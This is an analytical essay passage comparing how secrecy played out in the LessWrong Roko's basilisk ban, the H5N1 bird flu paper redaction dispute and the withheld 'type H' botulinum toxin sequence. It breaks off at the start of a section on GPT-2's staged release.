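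Quiet censorship might have worked better. A commenter on Bensinger's post claimed that a bot on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's capital letters and the rows of deleted comments were much more noticeable. Bostrom advised that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist.

### What hurt LessWrong's reputation

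Some of the harm came from the idea itself. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post by a blogger outside the community, says that the idea seems absurd to a typical person and had become a meme for mocking LessWrong. It embarrassed many members too. In the 2016 survey, 253 people considered thought experiments of this kind dangerous because they made everyone involved look foolish, while only 199 considered them dangerous for reasons related to decision theory.

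Almost anyone can publish on LessWrong, so one member's strange post is weak evidence about the forum. But by deleting it, Yudkowsky gave outsiders a reason to think it mattered. They saw the founder of a site about clear thinking respond with fury and a ban, and they concluded that he believed Roko's argument. He didn't believe Roko's version, but he did fear that a variant might work.

The refusal to explain left the mistake uncorrected. While the ban was in force, one member argued that it did more damage than the strange idea, because LessWrong's leaders seemed unable to learn from evidence that censorship was failing. The member had seen people on another forum suggest that Roko had discovered MIRI's secret motive. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, another member said that Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people got their information from RationalWiki when he had censored the subject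 on LessWrong for years.

Some members thought that Yudkowsky's manner made things worse. One advised him to sound amused instead of angry, and another proposed that MIRI sell plush basilisks to raise funds. By then, Yudkowsky had removed people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning, including several who had discussed the Slate article. He said in the thread that he had been removing people who made stupid comments, including those who mocked the basilisk. One person he had removed wrote that they had spent months wondering what they had done wrong. A more sympathetic member doubted that any response would have satisfied the critics.

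Nobody measured outsiders' trust before and after these events, so no one can say how much damage each did. The silence was probably the most damaging, because it lasted for years and would have been easy to avoid. Yudkowsky could have removed the post and, without repeating the argument, left a short notice saying that he thought it was wrong, that most commenters agreed, and that anyone who felt frightened could write to a named person for help.

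The ridicule may also have discouraged people from examining related ideas. One respondent to the 2016 survey wrote that the fuss had stopped most people, inside and outside LessWrong, from thinking about more plausible ideas based on acausal trade, in which agents cooperate by predicting each other without any contact. But a member in the xkcd thread was grateful for the episode, because they had idealised Yudkowsky "to an unhealthy degree" and seeing him make such an obvious mistake had made it easier to disagree with him.

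### The early account in 2025 and 2026

Since the ban ended, outsiders have been able to read LessWrong's own explanation. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article on religion and thought experiments like the basilisk, lists both LessWrong's wiki and RationalWiki in its references. Still, some early mistakes have survived.

Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, an article for the science news site IFLScience, attributed the sentence about nightmares to Yudkowsky, who had been quoting Roko. A commenter on Bensinger's post had made the same mistake in 2015, and Bensinger corrected it in the same thread. Felton does give the main objection to the argument, and says it is a little silly to worry about the idea literally.

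The basilisk was also back in the news that winter because of the Zizians, a group whose members were accused of violence. Longreads' *The Delirious Violent Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025) lists it among the ideas that make the group's story hard to explain.

In September 2026 the columnist Albert Burneko, in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, still described the basilisk as popular among rationalists and effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money. He presented it as an argument for building the AI, which reverses Roko's conclusion, and used it to criticise AI researchers who warn of human extinction while continuing their work. That criticism does not depend on what Roko meant. The ban cannot be the whole reason for the reversal, because Bensinger's correction had been public for almost eleven years. The reversed version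 is also easier to remember, since it turns a complicated objection to one AI design into a simple threat.

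## What did the attempt to redact the H5N1 bird flu papers achieve?

Unlike Roko's post, which was public for a few hours before Yudkowsky deleted it, the two bird flu papers were still unpublished when American officials intervened. In December 2011, the officials asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. For months, scientists and journalists argued about research that few of them could read, and many wrongly believed that the new virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air. The plan to redact then failed, and the journals published both papers in full.

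H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed almost 60% of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. It hardly ever spread between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily. In 2006 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for experiments to find out. NIH then funded several projects, including one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. By 2011 each team had made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. Fouchier's team had altered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka's had made a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus.

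### The advice to redact

The request to the journals came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). After someone mailed anthrax spores to American public figures in 2001, scientists wanted to show they could police dangerous research themselves. A National Academies panel proposed the board in 2004 and listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny. Keim, the board's acting chairman in 2011, thought the flu studies matched at least two of them. But the board had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. It had also never before advised anyone to withhold part of a paper. In 2005 it had recommended full publication of two papers on reconstructing the 1918 Spanish flu virus, a recommendation Keim later partly regretted.

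Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* gives an inside account of the review. On 12 October 2011 the manuscripts began to reach eight board members by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. They exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked redaction, which he thought was a slippery slope, but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, stressed that nobody could take the papers back once they were out.

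On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The government passed on this advice in December. Board members defended it in *Science* the next month, in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals (an "idea hazard" in Bostrom's terms) so that health agencies could prepare, but they did not want to explain how to make such a virus (a "data hazard").

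On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to suspend this kind of work for 60 days. They later extended the pause while governments reviewed laboratory safety.

### Who would get the full text?

The redaction plan needed a system for sending the removed details to people with a legitimate use for them, and none existed. The editors of both journals put off deciding whether to redact until the government explained how such a system would work, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. John Steinbruner of the University of Maryland was frustrated because he and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need to build one.

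Someone would have had to decide who qualified to receive the redacted details, send them securely to laboratories around the world and stop recipients from passing them on. *The Fight over Flu*, a comment in *Nature*, asked who would do this, but no agency volunteered.

Export law made it even harder to get the withheld details to the scientists who needed them. Controls on technology that could help someone make weapons also cover information. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired a study of these laws, explained in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share their results freely. Once the two teams agreed to limit access, they lost the exemption and could not freely share their results with colleagues abroad. Before foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the revised papers, officials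 had to obtain special licences from the American and Dutch governments, and the experts had to hand back their paper copies afterwards.

Redaction also faced a diplomatic obstacle. In 2011, after years of negotiation, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed to share samples of dangerous flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, could take redaction to mean that the United States was keeping health information from the people most at risk.

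The attempt to hide the details also came late. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, although he reportedly declined to name the exact mutations, according to the Biological Weapons Convention's *Avian Flu* (2012), a background paper for diplomats. More than 40 people had access to the manuscripts during the board's first review. In Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought NIH should never have funded the studies, said that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak.

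WHO held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February to look for a practical solution. Most of the 22 participants were flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security. Some participants thought that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what a redacted paper left out, because both teams had used familiar methods. This is a good argument against relying on redaction to stop experts, but redaction might still have slowed down people with weaker skills.

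The group concluded that nobody could set up a sharing system fast enough, and it preferred full publication. It wanted the journals to wait, however, until someone had explained the research to the public and reviewed the safety of the laboratories. Keim and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded both studies, did not support publishing in full, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). (CIDRAP is a research centre at the University of Minnesota with its own news service. Osterholm was its director.)

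### How lethal was the virus?

While the papers were under review, most people knew them only from conference talks and interviews. In September 2011 New Scientist reported from Malta that Fouchier's virus had spread to ferrets in separate cages and killed them. In January 2012 ABC News, which had visited his laboratory, reported that all 40 exposed ferrets had died. The New York Times called Fouchier's virus a "doomsday" virus.

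On 29 February, at a public meeting in Washington, Fouchier said that none of the ferrets infected through the air had died or become severely ill. The only ferrets that died had received very high doses directly into their lungs. This corrected a mistake about lethality that had lasted about five months. Cohen (2012), in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, wrote that the earlier debate had taken place "largely in an information vacuum".

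In *Science versus Spin* (2012), Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, collected Fouchier's public statements and argued that Fouchier had played up the danger while he wanted attention for his study and played it down once the alarm threatened publication. Sandman did not think the press was mainly to blame. The table compares what Fouchier and his institution said, or left uncorrected, with what he said later.

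| Subject | Before the Washington meeting | At the meeting and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrets infected through the air | Reports said they died, and Fouchier did not publicly dispute them | None died or became severely ill |
| Spread between ferrets | As efficient as seasonal flu | Less efficient than seasonal or pandemic flu |
| Deaths from natural H5N1 in people | 60% of infected people | The true rate is lower, because doctors miss mild cases |
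| Danger of a pandemic | The virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" | Past exposure to seasonal flu would protect most people from severe disease |

Fouchier replied that many quotations in the press were wrong, and that he had said both in Malta and in his original manuscript that the ferrets did not die. In *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, Yong (2012) asked him why he had not corrected the story sooner. Fouchier said he had not felt free to discuss details while *Science* and then the board were reviewing the paper. He spoke up only when the journal and NIH encouraged him to.

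If this is right, the review itself prolonged the error. But Kawaoka's paper was under the same review, and on 25 January he wrote in *Nature* that his virus had not killed any ferrets. Fouchier had also felt free to call his virus one of the most dangerous that anyone could make, and he stood by that remark in April. His institution claimed on its website that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", which nobody had tested. Sandman's wife and colleague, Jody Lanard, wrote to the institution and to Fouchier in January to ask for a correction but got no answer. The sentence stayed up until at least mid-May.

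Outsiders can't settle whether the original manuscript was misleading, because they have never seen it and nobody recorded the talk in Malta. Michael Imperiale, a board member who had read the manuscript, told *Science* that Fouchier's new account was "not what was in the paper", and that the paper had led the board to believe airborne infection was lethal. Fouchier said the information was there but could have been clearer. Sandman found nobody else who had read the manuscript and would say publicly that it was clear on this point.

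The error therefore persisted even among people who had access to the manuscripts. The board spent more than five weeks on them, and at least some members still misunderstood them. If more people had been able to read the manuscripts, flu specialists would probably have asked sooner exactly which animals died.

Open publication would not have settled every dispute. The debate over H5N1's fatality rate was open to anyone, and it concerned how many mild cases doctors never see. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes how the virologist Peter Palese thought the official rate was too high because it missed such cases, while Osterholm and a colleague argued that blood surveys supported a rate of 30% to 80%.

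The evidence on how easily the virus spread was weak. In one experiment that Fouchier described in Washington, three of four exposed ferrets caught it. With so few animals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%, so the result could not show whether the virus spread as well as seasonal flu. Fouchier also said in Washington that his experiments could not show how efficiently it spread. Once the papers were published, other scientists could make this objection in print, and *The Irrationality of GOF Avian Influenza Virus Research* did so in 2014.

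Sandman also complained that he could usually predict what experts on either side would say about technical matters, such as how well ferrets represent people, from whether they wanted the papers published. Several virologists and two board members told him privately that they were outraged at Fouchier, but few scientists criticised Fouchier in public. Sandman admitted that he was inferring Fouchier's motives, and he was not a flu scientist, so the dated quotations he gives are stronger evidence than his explanation of them.

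### Why the board changed its mind

At NIH's request, the board met on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts. Members read them in silence for two hours, heard from the authors and reportedly questioned Fouchier for another two. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

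The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The majority judged that the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future, because neither virus appeared to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence about H5N1 in the wild suggested that knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that redaction would damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus looked as dangerous as the natural strain it came from, and that his paper would enable misuse soon. They doubted that wild viruses would evolve as the laboratory viruses had, and worried that watching for the published mutations might distract from more important ones.

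The revisions partly explain the change. Keim suspected that the board would have voted against publication again if the papers had come back in their original form. But the revised papers mostly explained old data more clearly, as Fauci acknowledged. *Science* contacted seven board members after the Washington meeting, and all said that the clarifications had not, at first sight, changed their views. For Casadevall, the issue was still that a laboratory had made a virus able to spread between mammals. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against Fouchier's paper in March, saw no new evidence that its virus was less virulent than natural H5N1. According to Keim, even the 12 who voted in favour were uneasy about this uncertainty.

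The board's options had also changed. In November it had chosen a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In March the NIH director, Francis Collins, told members that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws ruled out any quick system for sharing the details selectively. They then had to choose between full publication and none. Ken Berns, another member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the truth was "they couldn't make redaction work". An unnamed member told CTV News that the board would have preferred to keep its original advice (*U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*).

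Keim and several colleagues likewise said afterwards that they still favoured controlled access. If just three of the 12 who voted for publication had backed redaction instead, Fouchier's paper would have lacked a majority. The vote therefore shows that these members preferred full publication to none, but it is poor evidence that most members had come to think the details safe to print.

In a letter of 12 April that leaked within a day, Osterholm accused officials of steering the result. He wrote that NIH had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". According to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves. He also said that nobody from frontline surveillance had spoken and that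 a classified security briefing was close to useless. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said he made "very valid points", and Relman thought they deserved serious attention.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that staff had sent Osterholm the draft agenda and found no comments from him, that he had not suggested any experts to invite, and that officials who worked on surveillance had attended. She also said that many members had told her the briefing was thorough. Osterholm maintained that he had recommended several experts, according to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

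It was reasonable to suspect that the meeting was rigged, because NIH had funded both studies, managed the board and funded many of its members' research. But this exchange does not show that anyone rigged it. Imperiale, who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that he had thought of the risk of offending his funder, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous".

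Outsiders also could not check the board's reasons for reversing its position and releasing the papers, because some of the new evidence about H5N1 in the wild was unpublished and the security briefing was classified. Several board members told CTV News that officials had posted the board's report without letting them approve the final wording.

The best-supported explanation for the votes seems to me to be that redaction was no longer an option, because members who disagreed about much else described this in the same way. The clearer manuscripts probably mattered too, especially for Kawaoka's less dangerous virus. There is little evidence of direct pressure on individual votes.

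### Months of delay and a new policy

The US government accepted the advice in April, but Fouchier still needed a Dutch export permit. According to Scudellari's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*, he thought the law did not cover his work and said he was ready to publish without a permit. The Dutch government eventually allowed publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June.

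The editor of *Science* had expected both papers to appear in mid-March, so the dispute delayed Kawaoka's by about seven weeks and Fouchier's by about fourteen. Even measured from October, when the board first received the papers, the delay was less than nine months. A delay protects people only if somebody uses the time, for instance to stockpile vaccine. The WHO group had asked for the delay mainly to explain the research to a frightened public and to review laboratory safety.

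The board kept one restriction, advising against adding any information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Fouchier had told the March meeting about a further, unpublished finding, and Osterholm expected it to restart the same argument. The board urged the government to have a secure system for sharing such results in place before the next case. A year later, researchers withheld a gene sequence from a botulism paper.

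A new American oversight policy probably mattered more than the delay. In 2007 the board had recommended that researchers and institutions identify dangerous projects early, but scientists resisted more paperwork and the government did little. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government released the policy, which for the first time required all federal research agencies to check proposals involving any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Agencies could demand safer methods, ask for redaction or withdraw funding. NIH said it had already reviewed its own projects and found fewer than ten that needed further attention.

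Ebright called the policy "a tremendous step forward", but he and Keim objected that it did not require independent review. The flu controversy clearly hastened the policy. But full publication in 2011 might have caused a similar uproar and led to the same policy, so the policy was only partly a result of the attempt to redact. Ehrlich wrote in *H5N1* in 2014 that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

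The losses are harder to measure. David Fidler, who teaches international law at Indiana University, thought the United States looked "dysfunctional" for funding the research and then trying to censor it. Keim said that everyone had disliked the redaction plan, from the researchers to the government officials who could not work out how to implement it. Osterholm's letter prompted a member of Congress to ask how officials had reached their decisions. These reactions suggest that the board lost credibility, but nobody surveyed outsiders before and after. Sandman thought scientists who dismissed the public's fears had also damaged trust in science. He regretted that the quarrel over publication had drawn attention away from the papers' warning that natural H5N1 might one day cause a pandemic.

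### Did publication help surveillance?

Supporters of publication had promised that knowing the mutations would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains early. Osterholm doubted this because experts at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that, without major new resources, the data would not fundamentally change surveillance in the affected countries.

Later publications give the supporters some backing. In 2014, *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* argued that mutations identified in studies of how H5N1 spreads help officials choose which viruses to prepare vaccines against. Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. A 2017 review, *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, reported that scientists had found some of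 the ferret mutations in natural H5N1, in both birds and infected people. It also said that gain-of-function results had informed surveillance and pandemic planning in parts of Asia and the Middle East.

So health officials did use this kind of research. But the review described the field as a whole, and using a list of mutations doesn't show that officials caught a dangerous strain sooner because of it. If the benefit was real, permanent redaction without a working system for sharing would have put it at risk. A delay of a few months probably did little harm, since surveillance programmes take years to change.

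### From redacting results to refusing funds

By 2026 the focus of American policy had shifted from what researchers should publish to which experiments the government should fund. On 20 July the White House science office approved a policy that replaced the 2024 oversight rules, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bars federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes. These include greater transmissibility and a changed host range, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Experiments like Fouchier's would therefore probably fall under the ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the government planned to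 implement the policy in mid-November, with a federal board to review proposals, and would explore further rules that might cover privately funded work. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad definition of the forbidden research will make the country less able to respond to future outbreaks.

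## How long did an error last in a botulism paper with its gene sequence withheld?

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a result without its most sensitive details, an approach *Science* and *Nature* had abandoned for the bird flu papers. A team at the California Department of Public Health had found a botulinum toxin and reported that no existing antitoxin could neutralise it. The journal let the team leave out the toxin's gene sequence. The report was wrong about the antitoxins, which did neutralise the toxin, though weakly, and the public learned this only 14 months later.

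### The claim

The bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* makes botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, which paralyses people by blocking signals from their nerves. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxin, which contains antibodies that bind to the toxin and disable it. By 2013 researchers knew of seven types of toxin, A to G, the last found in 1970. They tell the types apart by which antitoxin works, since antibodies that neutralise one type generally fail against the others.

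The usual test uses mice. If mice given a sample survive with type A antitoxin but not with the other antitoxins, the sample contains type A. Results take one to four days and vary a good deal, according to *Navigating the Complexities Involving the Identification of Botulinum Neurotoxins*.

The California strain came from a baby who had botulism and survived. It was hard to test because it made two toxins, type B and a smaller amount of an unfamiliar one. Mice could die of type B even when an antitoxin had disabled the other toxin. The team tried the seven antitoxins one at a time and in combinations, and then a US Army product that covered all seven types. None stopped the second toxin, so the team named it type H. The team also used rabbits to make a new antitoxin, which protected mice but was fairly weak.

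### Who decided to withhold the sequence?

Stephen Arnon, who led the California team, feared that someone could use the gene sequence to make the toxin before doctors had a treatment for it. The journal normally required authors to put such sequences in a public database but made an exception. David Hooper, its deputy editor, said in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* that the team would release the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

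Two critics would have preferred to wait and then publish everything. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the paper had little value without it and suggested holding the paper for a year or two. Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu paper American officials had tried to redact, took a similar view in Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery*. He added that laboratories elsewhere could not use the redacted papers to recognise the strain. But if the paper had been delayed, the scientists who later challenged its claim would not have known about it.

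The editors wrote that Arnon had consulted several federal agencies, including the FBI and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and had received approval to publish without the sequence. Hooper told Scientific American that the journal would have been uncomfortable with the plan without the agencies' opinions.

But the government had not approved the plan. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of the US health department that officials had never seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. The editors' mistake is understandable, because Korch had supported publication in January 2013, telling Arnon that the government's reviewers believed the findings should be published. But leaving out the sequence was Arnon's idea.

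The mistake spread to the press. In December 2013 a newspaper quoted Arnon as saying that federal recommendations had been "clear on the potential risks of publishing the gene sequence", and other outlets, including Medical Xpress (2013), repeated the quotation. Arnon told the journal's editors by email that the quotation was "bogus". The California department did not publicly correct the record until April 2014, when it admitted that it had wrongly told the media that federal agencies were behind the decision. For six months, readers had reason to think that the federal government had asked for secrecy, and they could not easily check because the consultations had been private.

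### Waiting for the strain

The government wanted the bacterial strain from Arnon. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?*, an investigation based partly on emails obtained under California's public records law, the CDC first asked for it in 2011. At a meeting on 29 May 2012, officials from several agencies asked again. They wanted to know whether the antitoxins in the national stockpile, and vaccines then in development, would work against the new toxin.

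Arnon was reluctant to hand over the strain. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at NIH, wrote to him that if the "unproductive conversations" continued, he would "declare defeat" on what might be a serious gap in the country's defences. The CDC received the strain in January 2014, more than two years after it first asked and three months after the papers came out.

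Other specialists also failed to get the sequence. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked repeatedly for it, or even part of it, so that laboratories could recognise the toxin in patients. He told NPR that Arnon had advised him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied these toxins for 30 years, also asked and got nothing. The journal's editors later said they had expected Arnon's team to share its strains and data with reputable scientists, but they had evidently not made this a condition of publication.

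Casadevall and five other biosecurity experts anticipated this difficulty in December 2013. They praised the journal's decision but asked how other scientists would get the data to confirm the work, and who would count as a responsible scientist. Nobody had settled either question before the papers appeared.

Arnon seems to have been sincerely worried about misuse. He told the editors that hackers might look for the sequence, and that his team had deleted potentially sensitive emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives. Leonard Smith, an Army researcher and friend of Arnon's who had wanted the strain two years earlier, said he respected Arnon's conviction but did not know whether the fear was justified. Rummel thought the sequence alone posed no real threat.

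### What critics could work out from the paper

The redacted papers still contained clues to the error. *Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2014), the California team's second paper, in its abstract described the part of the toxin that attaches to nerves as "type A-like" but maintained that type A antitoxin did not neutralise the toxin.

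In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) used the published results to argue that the toxin was probably a hybrid of types A and F. He also pointed out that the effects of two toxins are hard to tell apart in mice when one is much more abundant, and asked whether the team had checked that its antitoxins worked. Rummel also suspected a hybrid. The journal sent Johnson's letter to the California department, which chose not to reply.

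Johnson was right about the hybrid. But without the strain or the sequence he could only show that the claim was doubtful, and non-specialist readers would have had little reason to believe him over the team that had done the experiments.

### The correction

The main claim was overturned less than a year after the CDC got the strain. In December 2014 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the full sequence. The same month, Robert Tauxe of the CDC explained the finding in NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*. He compared the toxin to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. The scissors cut a protein inside nerve cells, and they are attached to a larger handle, which the immune system mostly recognises. The new toxin's scissors were like type F's and its handle was much like type A's, so antibodies against type A could stop it.

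A CDC laboratory study, *Functional Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, supported this account in 2015. Antibodies against type A captured the toxin, but the toxin cut a different nerve protein from the one type A cuts, at the same place as a known variety of type F.

Susan Maslanka of the CDC and her colleagues published the full evidence on antitoxins online on 10 June 2015, in *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H* (2016). In mice and in nerve cells, existing type A antitoxins completely eliminated the new toxin's effects. To neutralize both of the strain's toxins, the researchers needed type A and type B antitoxins together. The standard American treatment for botulism contains both antitoxins.

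The error lasted 14 months from publication to public correction, and 20 months until a journal printed the evidence. For the six months in between, people had to trust the CDC that the paper was wrong. When the FDA scientists released the sequence, apparently nobody had yet published data showing that an existing antitoxin worked. Maslanka told CIDRAP that the FDA scientists relied on preliminary results CDC colleagues had shared with them.

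The California team withheld the sequence because it believed that no antitoxin worked, and it promised to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed. The government had one in its stockpile all along. Other laboratories needed the strain, or at least the sequence, to test the team's belief, so the secrecy kept them from checking the reason given for it.

### Did the sequence or the strain matter more?

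I think the refusal to share the strain delayed the correction more than the redaction did, although the redaction made the paper famous.

The dispute was over whether antibodies could neutralise the toxin, and the direct way to find out was to test the toxin itself. A sequence could show that the toxin resembled types A and F, but the California team had the whole sequence and still reached the wrong conclusion. Anyone who had the strain could also sequence the toxin gene, which is how researchers eventually got around the redaction. Getting from the sequence to a toxin that could be tested was harder, though Johnson told NPR that his laboratory could have settled the matter from the gene alone.

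Arnon had been holding on to the strain since at least 2011, long before the journal agreed to redact anything. If the CDC had received it at the end of that year and worked as fast as it did in 2014, it would have had an answer by the end of 2012. The team submitted its papers in May 2013, so the mistake might never have been published. This estimate is rough, because the CDC may have worked faster in 2014 with a public controversy to resolve. But according to AMICOR's *As new botulism threat implodes, more questions* (2015), a repost of a *Science* report, many botulism researchers also said that the episode could have ended much earlier, or never begun, if Arnon had shared the strain.

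Withholding the sequence kept laboratories from developing a test for the toxin and specialists from checking for themselves that it was a hybrid. Lewis and colleagues point out that restricting both the strain and the sequence also reduced the number of groups that could work on a treatment, which the team was waiting for.

Paul Keim, one of the six experts who had praised the redaction, had chaired the biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute. He still defended the redaction in a commentary published with the CDC's results. He argued that the redacted paper had warned people of a danger without helping anyone exploit it, and that vetted laboratories had eventually tested the claim under existing rules for dangerous agents. But he thought Arnon's team should have shared the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and could have sent the sequence to other researchers in confidence.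 He called it unethical to hold up competitors for "personal, professional or commercial motives", though CIDRAP's account of the commentary gives no evidence that Arnon had such motives. Keim suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold the data, or that secrecy could end automatically on a set date. A set date would have helped here because the sequence would have been released whether or not the claim was true.

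The California department replied that such discoveries were unusual for it and that, since there was "no immediate threat", it had chosen to proceed carefully. This is hard to reconcile with the original reason for secrecy. According to an editorial published with the papers, the authors thought the sequence posed "an immediate and unusually serious risk to society". If they were right, it was urgent to find out whether the stockpiled antitoxin worked.

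### How wrong was the first report?

The California team's test was difficult because, as later work found, antitoxins neutralise this toxin far less efficiently than ordinary type A. Azarnia Tehran and Pirazzini (2018), in *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, put the difference at between 20-fold and more than 500-fold, depending on the antitoxin. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, gave a range of 16-fold to 1,080-fold. Arnon and another member of the original team co-authored the 2019 paper, so they had an interest in showing that they had been partly right, but the two Padua researchers who wrote the 2018 review had no part in the discovery.

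These figures are consistent with the CDC's finding that type A antitoxin eliminates the toxin's effects, because a weak antitoxin can still work if enough is used. They may also explain the first team's error, because a test using an ordinary amount of antitoxin could easily miss such weak neutralisation.

This may not be the whole explanation. Fan and colleagues report that early tests failed even at an antitoxin-to-toxin ratio of 595 to 1, while later ones succeeded at ratios between 20 to 1 and 200 to 1. Maslanka suggested that the California team's antitoxin, an older, never-licensed Army product, might have been less potent than the one her group used. She called this "just my guess", and it does not explain why the single-type antitoxins, which the CDC supplied, also failed.

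Scientists also still disagreed about whether the toxin was new. Some renamed it FA, because its genes resemble those of types F and A. Fan and colleagues preferred HA. They made 21 antibodies against the part of the toxin that does not resemble type A. Only one attached to any of the seven known types, and it bound weakly to one variety of type F. Most of the toxin is therefore unfamiliar to the immune system. By 2018 researchers were using all three names.

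Given the weak neutralisation, Fan and colleagues calculated that one vial of the standard antitoxin might not be enough for some people poisoned by this toxin. They advised doctors to watch for relapses and consider giving a second dose early.

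## What did the staged release of GPT-2 gain and cost?

Outsiders need the trained model to properly test a claim about an AI system, just as they needed the bacterial strain to properly test the botulism claim. In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a model that could write paragraphs of plausible English. OpenAI held back the full version because people might use it to deceive others, and released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months.

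### What OpenAI feared

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues any passage a user gives it by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. In the best-known sample, GPT-2 continued an invented news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The continuation introduced a fictional biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, and used his name consistently for several paragraphs.

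GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the results were reasonable, but the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. GPT-2 used the same method as an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and more than ten times as much training data.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

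In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published a second version of GPT-2.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the process and a model agreement for sharing systems with partners |
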